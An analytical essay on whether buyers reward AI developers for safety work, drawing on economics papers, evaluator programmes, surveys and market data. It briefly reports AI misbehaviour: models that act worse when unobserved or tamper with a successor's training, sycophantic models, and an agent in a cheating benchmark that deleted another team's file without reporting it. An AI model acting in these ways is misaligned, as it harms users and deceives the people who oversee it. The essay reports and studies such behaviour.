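George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the classic account of a market in which buyers cannot see quality. In its used-car example, rescaled here to dollars, owners value their cars at anywhere from $0 to $2,000, evenly spread, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car should therefore be sold, but only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars they value at $1,000 or less. These cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price falls, owners withdraw the best remaining cars, and the average car is again worth less to buyers than the price. Because this happens at every price, no cars are sold.

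AI differs in that a developer chooses how safe to make its product. If it spends an extra $100 million reducing dangers that buyers cannot see, it must still charge the same as a rival that spent nothing. Akerlof's account fits best where the developer knows about a problem and the buyer does not, such as a weakness found in internal tests or an unpublicized near miss. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, but leave much of this undisclosed.

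Akerlof's account fits less well where the developer doesn't know whether its model is safe either. According to the same report, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, as engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must. A developer therefore cannot prove that its model is safe, even if it is. Akerlof discussed guarantees as one remedy. They work when the seller can afford to honour them, but a developer worth $10 billion cannot credibly guarantee a customer against $100 billion of damage.

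*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, distinguishes qualities that a customer can check before buying, qualities that show up in use, and "credence qualities", which ordinary use never reveals. The buyer of a used car learns its quality after a few months of driving it. One of the paper's examples of a credence quality is the need for an appendix removal. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so cannot learn from experience whether the operation was necessary.

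A buyer can compare AI models' prices and speeds before choosing one, and public reliability tests give some information about errors. Broken code and invented facts turn up in use, often within days. But a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or a tendency to behave worse when nobody is watching, can go unnoticed for as long as the firm uses the model. The firm also may not notice the difference between one disaster in a million tasks and one in ten million until a disaster happens.

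### Reputation

Buyers who cannot judge a product in advance can still stop buying from a seller that breaks its promises. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), worked out when this threat is enough to keep the seller honest. Customers pay a price above cost, and the seller earns that margin only as long as it keeps its promises. It stays honest if the future profits it would lose are worth more than what it could save by cheating.

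Suppose a developer earns $10 million a month because customers trust it, and could save $2 million a month by skimping on safety work that customers cannot see. At an interest rate of 1% a month, its reputation is worth $1 billion. If exposure would end its profits permanently, skimping is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 0.2% a month, or about once in 42 years.

Market discipline can work even if skimping on reliability is not very likely to be exposed. If skimping leads to a one-in-a-million failure and the developer's customers together run a million tasks a month, they will see about one failure a month on average. For a one-in-a-billion failure, the average wait is about 83 years, and skimping is profitable. Concern for reputation can therefore deter much rarer failures than any single customer could, and rarer ones still as the developer grows. But this works only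 if news of the failure spreads and people trace it to the right cause. The developer's losses are also limited. If it has $1 billion to lose, it risks the same amount whether the failure costs the world $1 billion or $100 billion.

In Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), customers judge a seller by its past quality, and the premium needed to sustain good quality rises with the time they take to notice a change. If careful work costs an extra $0.50 per task and customers notice skimping after a month, a margin of half a cent above that extra cost is enough to keep the seller careful at the same 1% interest rate. If they take ten years to notice, the margin has to be $1.15. A newcomer must also supply careful work at the price of careless work until customers have learned the difference. A start-up whose main selling point was a lower risk of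 disaster could therefore run out of money long before its record demonstrated that lower risk.

### Effort moves to what buyers measure

The earlier illustration split safety work into T, which prevents visible failures, and S, which prevents catastrophes, and took the amount of each as given. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) suggests why a developer might do plenty of T and little S. They studied an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured duties makes the employee work harder at them, and also means that time spent on the others involves forgoing bonus pay. In their example, a teacher paid by test results drills pupils for the test and spends less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear expression. When the unmeasured duties matter enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat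 salary.

Unlike a school that can drop its bonus scheme, AI buyers cannot collectively agree to stop preferring models that make fewer mistakes. If a developer has 100 safety researchers and cannot easily hire more, each contract it loses because its model invented facts is a reason to move some of them away from studying deception or loss of control. In that case, demand for reliability not only fails to reward work on tail risk but also draws researchers away from it.

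Customers may still pay for some protection they never asked for, because research that makes models follow instructions more faithfully may reduce both ordinary errors and dangerous behaviour. The amount of overlap between reliability work and safety work matters more to the dispute than how strongly customers feel about errors, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

There is some evidence of the harmful case at a small scale. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer, a trait that users notice. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

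### Users who trust or check

These papers say little about how much effort users will put into checking. A group of models from evolutionary game theory covers this. In these models, people copy whoever is doing better, so nobody has to be fully rational. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. Its users deal with the same developer over many rounds. Some always use the product without checking, and some never use it. Others check every round and stop using the product after an unsafe one. Another group checks until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, and then checks only now and then. The rest mostly stop checking once a developer has repeatedly let them down. Developers are either safe, which costs extra, or unsafe, which brings a penalty whenever someone uses the product.

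In the main example, each developer and user meet for ten rounds. The developer earns 4 points per round of use, but loses 0.5 if it is safe or 0.1, as a penalty, if it is unsafe. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 points every round from every user. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 every round from a user who never checks, but only once from a user who does, because that user then leaves. These payoffs imply that, if everyone at least tries the product, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one only when more than about 89% of users never check. If more than about 11% check, being safe earns more, which also protects the users who don't check.

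Bashir and colleagues find three simple long-run outcomes. Safe, widely used AI lasts if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. If the penalty is smaller and unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, everyone may end up using unsafe AI. If unsafe AI leaves users worse off than no AI, developers can get stuck making unsafe products that nobody uses.

The cost of checking affects which outcome the population reaches. When that cost is low, the simulated developers become safe even though the penalty is only a fifth of the cost of safety. At 0.5 points per check, behaviour cycles. Users stop checking when developers are safe, developers then cut corners, and users start checking again. When a check costs 1 point, which is a quarter of what a user gains from a safe product, most users stop checking, developers exploit them and adoption collapses. In a second version, where users and developers learn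 by trial and error, safe development survives at higher checking costs because a few users keep experimenting with checks.

When errors are visible, a few demanding customers are enough to discipline a developer. The paper's model assumes that a check always reveals whether the developer is safe, but checking a single output from an AI system can't reveal its tail risk, and checking a large batch is hardly better. The demanding 11% of customers would watch carefully and see nothing wrong. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out incidents that are only partly visible, and it recommends audits, reports from adversarial testing and independent evaluations to make checking easier.

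Users would then be relying on the checkers. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this situation with users, developers and regulators, who may be private auditors with their own interests. Enforcing the rules costs money, and a regulator is funded whenever people use AI, whether or not it did its job. So regulators always do better by cutting corners, and developers then ignore the rules. Heavier fines make no difference, because nobody imposes them. In the model, governments can produce some safe development by rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers, if the AI is not too risky for users. Letting users see each regulator's record and refuse AI approved by a bad one also works, as long as enforcement is not too expensive. Outside checks on AI therefore help buyers only if someone can tell whether the checkers are doing their job.

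### Outside testers

Sceptics of market discipline have to account for good testers, who can find rare failures that buyers would probably miss. The rule of three applies to tasks drawn at random, but a tester can choose which tasks to try. Suppose a model fails once in a million tasks overall, and all the failures come from one unusual kind of request. Such requests make up one task in 100,000, and the model fails on a tenth of them. A tester who suspects that kind of request has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure in 30 trials. If the tester finds nothing, though, some other kind of request may still be dangerous.

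A tester inside the company can also look for the causes of a failure before it happens. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, when the developer is using the model internally. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. The risk also depends heavily on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model. Customers could not learn any of this from their own records.

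In autumn 2026 two leading developers began giving independent evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and the company cannot veto its reports. Anthropic can, however, remove confidential information from them.

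The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone can therefore read an outside judgement about tail risk that is partly unwelcome to the developer. The evidence behind such conclusions is harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

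A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An ordinary customer is unlikely to see evidence that was withheld from a parliamentary committee.

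OpenAI announced its own embedded assessment scheme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assignments are narrower than general access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access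 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The firm in the hypothetical purchase, with $1 billion at stake, would find this evidence only slightly useful. A verdict of "low" could mean one disaster in a million tasks or one in ten million. To compare the two models, the firm would also need a verdict on the other one from someone who had asked the same questions with the same access, and nobody has yet agreed what those questions are. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and that developers do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.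 It is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests mean anything more than that the model learned in training to do well on them. The reports also arrive late for a buyer. METR published its verdict on the July models almost four months later.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators confirm or refute specific safety claims made by developers. If several developers made the same claim and the same evaluator tested it, a buyer could compare them. Insurers and very large customers would probably use such comparisons first, since they have the most to lose and have the resources to read the reports. Until then, a buyer can choose to buy only from developers that admit outside evaluators and publish their conclusions. But every developer that does so meets this requirement equally, so it gives none of them a reason to keep a safety gain.

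## Surveys and choice experiments: what buyers say they want

Surveys are one way to find out whether buyers care about tail risk they cannot measure. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned engineers who build AI agents for businesses. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, whose answers covered 86 systems in production or on trial with real users. Most of the researchers work at universities, and their funders include Google, Amazon and IBM.

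### Teams that run AI agents

Pan and colleagues report that reliability is these teams' main difficulty. They asked survey respondents to sort five categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment". Only 29 people with deployed systems answered, and 11 (38%) put "core technical performance" first. That category includes reliability, but also speed, scale and use of computing resources. Five people put compliance and user trust first, and one chose transparency and governance. None of the categories mentions rare, severe harm.

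The rest of the study is better evidence because it covers what teams gave up to get reliable results. Of the deployed agents, 68% take ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Among the 31 respondents who said how they check outputs, 74% rely on people, 52% use another AI model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules. Many combine these methods. Six of the 20 interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything, and three keep them in a test environment away from live systems. The models of 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the step limits have probably loosened since.

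These teams accept less capability in return for fewer errors, as advocates of market discipline would expect. But they produce much of that reliability themselves. They test the most powerful models they can get on their own tasks, choose the one that performs best, and then add limits and checks, much as the firms in Tsoy's model add to the developer's safety work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a similar point about coding assistants, which spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the output.

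Some of these limits also reduce tail risk, because an agent that cannot change a database cannot delete it. But a team that imposed such a limit because of everyday mistakes has a reason to lift it once a better model makes fewer of them, and lifting it also removes the protection against the rare disaster.

The interviews also showed that some teams keep an old model running alongside the new one, because the new model can break an agent carefully tuned to the old one. These customers would gain something from less frequent releases, though they are concerned about compatibility rather than danger.

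### What executives tell pollsters

Most other surveys question executives. The consulting firm EY's AI Pulse Survey has polled at least 500 senior American decision-makers about twice a year since 2024. In December 2026 EY (2026) announced the results of the sixth wave under the headline "C-suites Prioritize AI Trust and Data Control Over Deployment Speed". According to EY, leaders willingly accept higher overheads and slower rollouts in exchange for securing their data, governing autonomous systems and depending less on a single supplier. This willingness supports the market-discipline view. Better governance of autonomous systems could also prevent some severe failures, but data security and supplier independence have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

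An earlier poll seems to conflict with this. In March, EY (2026) reported that 85% of 500 leaders at large American technology companies put speed to market first and managed regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolved. The other 15% chose "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". The words "exhaustive" and "total" would put off many careful executives, and there was no option for moderate vetting. The question was also about the companies' own launches, whereas the AI Pulse Survey covers many industries, so the difference between the polls is not evidence that executives became more cautious during 2026.

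EY (2026) surveyed 534 leaders in April and May 2026 for the fifth wave of its AI Pulse Survey. Of those whose organisations were investing in AI, 82% were worried about the cost of using it. Among those whose tools charge by usage, 29% said these costs had led them to speed up their AI rollout, and 15% to slow it down. In response to another question, 93% agreed that organisations need a proper governance framework before employees can safely build software with AI, though few people would disagree with that. In the same release, George Haggar, who leads EY's risk consulting in the Americas, said such guardrails "serve as a catalyst for organizations to safely accelerate". For these customers, better controls are a way to go faster, as the theory of risk compensation predicts.

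EY sells advice on AI governance, and it publishes the survey, *Is the greatest AI risk moving too slow or too fast?* (2026), among the services on its website. Its other releases also suggest a need for that advice. In September EY (2026) warned that companies' controls were falling behind their use of AI, and in December EY (2026) announced that organisations with connected controls over their agents were more likely to report greater savings. That finding may only mean that well-run companies have both good controls and good results. A weaker example is The Information's *Trustworthy AI as a value lever*, sponsored content which reports that 71% of a sample of about 150 readers called trust in AI key to business outcomes, though they didn't have to give anything up to say so.

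Executives' answers about their own plans are not very reliable either. In 2025, 35% of leaders in EY's survey expected their organisation to be spending at least $10 million on AI a year later, but only 23% of the 2026 sample reported doing so. Similarly, 18% expected to commit at least half of their total budget to AI, but only 3% reported doing so. The comparison is rough because different people may have answered each time. But if executives misjudge their budgets by this much, their stated readiness to accept slower rollouts is weak evidence of what they will do.

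Results also vary greatly with the wording. In EY's fifth wave, 98% of leaders at companies investing in AI said they had seen a positive return. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), only 37% of respondents attributed any effect on their organisation's operating profit to AI. Both figures could be right, since a project can pay for itself without visibly affecting company profits. A poll on whether buyers "value trust" is at least as open to interpretation.

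The executives who answer these surveys may not be the people who choose the model. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026) surveyed 306 leaders responsible for corporate AI strategy and found that the chief executive had the final say on major AI investments at 40% of organisations. The engineers whom Pan and colleagues interviewed chose models by testing them. A company's engineers can therefore pick whichever model scores highest even when its chief executive tells pollsters that trust comes first.

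### What "trust" and "risk" mean

Executives who say they worry about AI risk may be thinking of an invented fact, a leaked document or a supplier that raises its prices, and a developer would respond to each differently. Besides the EY polls, three surveys show this range of concerns. McKinsey's 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in 105 countries. Computing's *AI adoption accelerates despite fears of an AI winter, says research* describes a survey of more than 1,500 executives around the world. IBM asked 1,000 senior executives about their dependence on AI suppliers, according to a summary by Rallies, an investment website.

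| Meaning of "trust" or "risk" | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | McKinsey, 2025 | Nearly a third reported harm from inaccurate AI |
| Data leaks | EY, March 2026 | 45% had a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year, through AI tools that staff used without permission |
| Control of data | Computing | 54% prioritise keeping confidential data under their own control |
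| Insecure or unapproved software built with AI | EY, July 2026 | 34% named unapproved systems as a barrier, 33% compliance and governance, 32% cybersecurity |
| Supplier failure | IBM, reported by Rallies | 81% said that losing a supplier for seven days would cause severe or critical disruption |
| Rare, severe harm caused by the model | None of these surveys | No result |

None of these results concerns tail risk from the model itself. IBM's question about losing a main supplier for a week comes closest, since that would be rare and costly, and executives evidently can answer questions about such events. But a company can protect itself from an outage by keeping a second supplier, which does not prevent a model from causing a disaster.

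Demand for control of data seems strong enough to affect purchases. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that a more capable model can lose a sale if the customer's lawyers or security staff object to how long the supplier keeps its data. If so, some buyers do give up capability for data protection, contrary to the simplest sceptical view. But this protection can reduce safety. Developers keep records of use partly to detect misuse, so a developer that deletes them immediately is less likely to notice a customer planning an attack.

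In 2025 CIO Dive reported on an earlier EY poll of 500 decision-makers, who named cybersecurity, privacy, gaps in company policy and a lack of regulation among the barriers to adopting AI agents. Some of them would presumably buy more if a regulator set a fixed standard.

### Putting a price on a feature

A choice experiment asks people to choose between products that differ in several ways, including price, so they cannot ask for everything. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, ran one in June 2026 with 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou, who works for the company Profound, recruited the participants through an online panel. Each participant made six choices between two invented subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied in monthly price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether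 the developer trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

Zou estimated how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a plan, then compared that with the effect of price. An extra dollar a month lowered the chance by about one percentage point. A promise that no person would review the conversations raised it by 11.6 points, about as much as an $11 monthly discount would.

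| Feature of the plan | Value per month | For the most sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $4.35 |

People therefore say they would pay for features that don't make a model more capable, and would pay more when the task is sensitive. This gives some support to the idea that demand for protection grows with the stakes. But the feature they valued most is not clearly good for safety, because human review is one way to discover that someone is misusing a model or that the model is behaving badly. A developer that offered this feature would have to find such cases another way.

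Zou's survey also found only a loose connection between concern and action. More than 80% of users said they were concerned about how developers use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on what they write. Knowing this was associated with using 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats or deleting history, while an extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. People who know the policy may be more careful in general. Still, concern about disasters is likely to lead to even less action, because a developer's training policy is easy to look up, whereas nobody publishes a comparable figure for tail risk.

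The users in Zou's sample trusted Anthropic's Claude most. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher. But Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. In coding, however, it was the main assistant for a third of users. Trust may well have contributed to that, but so could coding ability.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents for work and everyday life, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something for an agent, with odds about 1.5 times as high for each additional unit of trust. Among those willing to pay, however, trust had no significant effect on the amount. If buyers of particular models behave the same way, greater trust would bring a developer more paying customers but not higher prices.

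Choice experiments can also measure how much people value accuracy and testing. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) asked Danish adults to choose between hypothetical AI systems for use in hospitals. They cared most that a doctor remained responsible for the decision, followed by an explanation of the AI's advice and testing for discrimination. All three mattered more than accuracy. The participants were not paying, and a wider gap in accuracy between the systems could have changed the order, but their answers suggest that people value human supervision in its own right. A developer or hospital that dropped the supervision because the system had become more accurate would be going against that preference.

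None of these experiments measures what buyers would pay to reduce tail risk. An experimenter could add tail risk to Zou's design by offering one plan whose model causes a disaster once in a million tasks and another whose model does so once in ten million. The answers would be hard to interpret, though. In theory, when a risk is small, a reduction ten times as large should be worth about ten times as much. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys about health risks in *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999) and found that the amounts people said they would pay usually rose far less than that. If buyers answered the same way, the estimated price of tail risk would depend heavily on which probabilities the experimenter chose.

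Hypothetical answers also tend to be too high. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found that, in the median case, people said they would pay 35% more than they paid when the money was real. For AI, *LifeVal* (2026) compared a ranking of what people would pay for help with various activities against household spending, wages and other outside measures. The match was only moderate, and those measures accounted for about 40% of the variation, but a service can be useful even if people don't already spend much on it.

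Some researchers avoid the problem by using real money. Participants in *PRISM-X* (2026) bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI models, knowing that their bid could not affect the price. A person who bids $8 for a model that costs $3 pays $3, and one who bids less than the cost gets nothing, so it is best to bid what the subscription is worth to them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses a similar auction for the chance to earn 50 cents by completing a task with an AI tool, so someone who bids 25 cents must think the chance of success is at least even.

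Auctions like these suit everyday errors, because participants can see a model fail and then lower their bids. They would not work for tail risk, because no experimenter can raise the stakes to a billion dollars. With 50 cents at stake, cutting the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

### Flattering answers

Reliability is only worth supplying if customers prefer correct answers when they get them. Several experiments have tested this by studying sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed thousands of pairs of answers that people had compared when rating a model for training. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a person preferred. In a separate test, people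 usually, but not always, chose a correct answer over a well-written one that endorsed a misconception.

Flattery does better in conversations about users' own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their past with either a flattering model or one that could disagree with them. Those who got the flattering model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer relying on such ratings would conclude that the flattering model was the better product. OpenAI made roughly this mistake with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

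Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, found the same preference in politics. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged their views. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. If surveyed, these people would probably have said they wanted an unbiased assistant, but a developer that supplied one would probably have lost them as users.

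In *Flattering to Deceive*, María Victoria Carro (2024) found the opposite when the questions had known answers. One group used the standard version of ChatGPT and another used a version built to agree with them. All participants could check the model's answers, and after the first tasks they could choose whether to keep using it. Those with the agreeable version said they trusted it less and were less likely to keep using it.

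A company that tests models on invoices it has already processed is in much the same position as Carro's participants, and will probably reject a sycophantic model. An executive who asks a model whether a planned merger makes sense has no known correct answer to check against, and may well prefer a model whose answer supports the plan.

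## Market data: which models buyers choose

Purchases are better evidence than survey answers because a buyer who picks one model gives up money or the use of another. The most detailed study of such purchases uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of AI models and pay by the amount of text. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's data with company records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, relies on the OpenRouter data.

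OpenRouter publishes each model's price and the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) it processes. The researchers collected these figures daily for 2025, as well as prices back to July 2023. OpenRouter also sorts a random sample of requests by use, such as programming, law or translation. The Azure records show which models individual companies used between July 2023 and June 2025, though they mostly cover OpenAI's models. The study compares capability using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. In 2025 the index combined eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, following instructions and handling long documents. It covers about half of the models on OpenRouter, which account for 87% of the tokens.

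OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups. Programming accounts for nearly half of recent tokens and role-play for roughly 15%. The data excludes ChatGPT subscriptions. The shares are measured in tokens, so one heavy user can outweigh a thousand light ones. Neither data set records how often a model failed after someone bought it.

### Better models at a steady price

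A model as good as the original GPT-4 became about a thousand times cheaper in two years. Buyers on OpenRouter could have kept the same capability and saved nearly all their money, but they moved to better models. Half of the tokens in January 2025 came from models scoring above 0.30 on the index, and by December that midpoint had risen to 0.44. Over the year the average price stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the blogger asator quotes the journal version: "Firms are not simply buying the same intelligence more cheaply."

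Buyers used a large price cut to get more powerful models, much as sceptics of market discipline say developers use safety gains. This looks like demand for capability, but it could also be demand for reliability, because a model with a higher score usually makes fewer mistakes on the tasks a customer already has. A company that upgraded to stop its coding agent from breaking things would look the same in these data as one that upgraded to give the agent harder work.

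The steady average is also a price per token, which may not track the price of a finished job. In September 2026 OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the new model used a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so each task cost about the same. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, estimates that total spending by OpenRouter's customers rose from about $85,000 a day in January 2025 to over $200,000 a day in April.

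How much capability people buy depends heavily on what they use it for. In late 2025, the average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Demirer and colleagues describe programming as relying on models close to the frontier, but the best available model scored above 0.7. Only about a tenth of all tokens came from models scoring above 0.6.

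Prices vary even more. Customers working on search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The low legal price fits poorly with the view that buyers pay for reliability where mistakes are serious, since an invented court case can do a lawyer great harm. However, some of these customers may be sorting documents in bulk, and law firms with more at stake may buy their AI elsewhere.

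One condition under which a developer keeps its safety gains is that customers already have all the capability they want. Many translators on OpenRouter seem close to that point, since they choose models with less than half the top translation score. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2", Anthropic's most capable public model. But developers build their most powerful models for customers who still want more capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. For work of that kind, a developer can still sell whatever extra capability a safety gain allows.

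### The premium for closed models

Anyone can download and run an open-source model, whereas a closed model is available only from its developer or the developer's partners. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same index score. Yet open models handled only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025. Their share rose to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. In their introduction, Demirer and colleagues describe the share as "consistently below 30%", which doesn't fit the August figure. If every open token were 87% cheaper than a closed one, a 25% share of tokens would amount to about 4% of spending.

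Advocates of market discipline could take this as a premium for reliability and argue that customers have noticed closed models failing less often in ways the index misses. The study offers other explanations that fit equally well. The index may miss some kinds of capability, or buyers may worry about privacy or security, distrust less familiar brands or want better customer support.

Part of the price gap probably reflects competition between sellers rather than what buyers value. Any company with enough chips can offer an open model, and at least ten companies offer each of the 14 most widely available ones. These companies compete on price, while the developer of a closed model can set its own price. Open models would therefore be cheaper even if customers considered them just as good, but this doesn't explain why more customers don't switch to them. Brand is unlikely to explain the whole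 price gap, because the 87% estimate allows for each developer's general price level.

Claude's early success looks most like buyers paying extra for a model they trust. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and solved 60.4% of the problems on a coding test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and solved 72.9%, yet Claude remained more popular on OpenRouter. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, better integration with coding tools, or qualities that the tests missed. Google had also limited how much customers could use an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which held down its share. When Claude 3.7 came out, nearly all of its users switched from Claude 3.5, and rival models lost hardly any users.

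xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share of usage within a week of its release in August 2025. It was fast and cheap, and one popular coding app offered it free. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued to follow its earlier trend, so most of Grok's traffic was probably new. Some programmers evidently kept using a more expensive model while others took whatever cost least, but the data don't show whether the first group was paying for fewer errors.

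The study's cleanest comparison, between hosts offering the same open model on the same day, cannot settle this either. A host charging 1% less processes about 1.1% more tokens, and slower hosts process fewer. But since every host runs the same model, the model's tendency to invent facts or cheat is practically the same at all of them.

### Models that guess and models that cheat

Independent testers now publish figures for two failures that customers might care about. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and lets them say they don't know. A model that doesn't answer correctly has either guessed wrong or abstained, and the hallucination rate is the share of these cases in which it guessed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm's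 other results from autumn 2026 include 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model with a high rate can still get most of its answers right. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 40, giving about 24 wrong answers. A more cautious model answers only 45 correctly but guesses on just 11% of the rest, giving about six wrong answers. The first model gives 15 more right answers and about 18 more wrong ones. A buyer should prefer it if a wrong answer does less than about 85% as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone brainstorming might choose the first model and an accountant the second, though both understand reliability.

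Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to measure cheating by agents. The tracker gives each model ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often it takes a forbidden or deceptive shortcut. One task asks the agent to free up space in a shared file store. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

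| Model | Intelligence Index, November 2026 | Hallucination rate | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% | Between 8.0% and 19.5%, the range for Gemini 4 models |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% | 1.1% |

Cheating is least common in the models that guess the most. The ranking changes again for prompt injection, where Google's newest models are among the hardest to attack. A customer therefore cannot simply buy "the reliable model", and a developer can truthfully advertise whichever result suits it. The cheating figures are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

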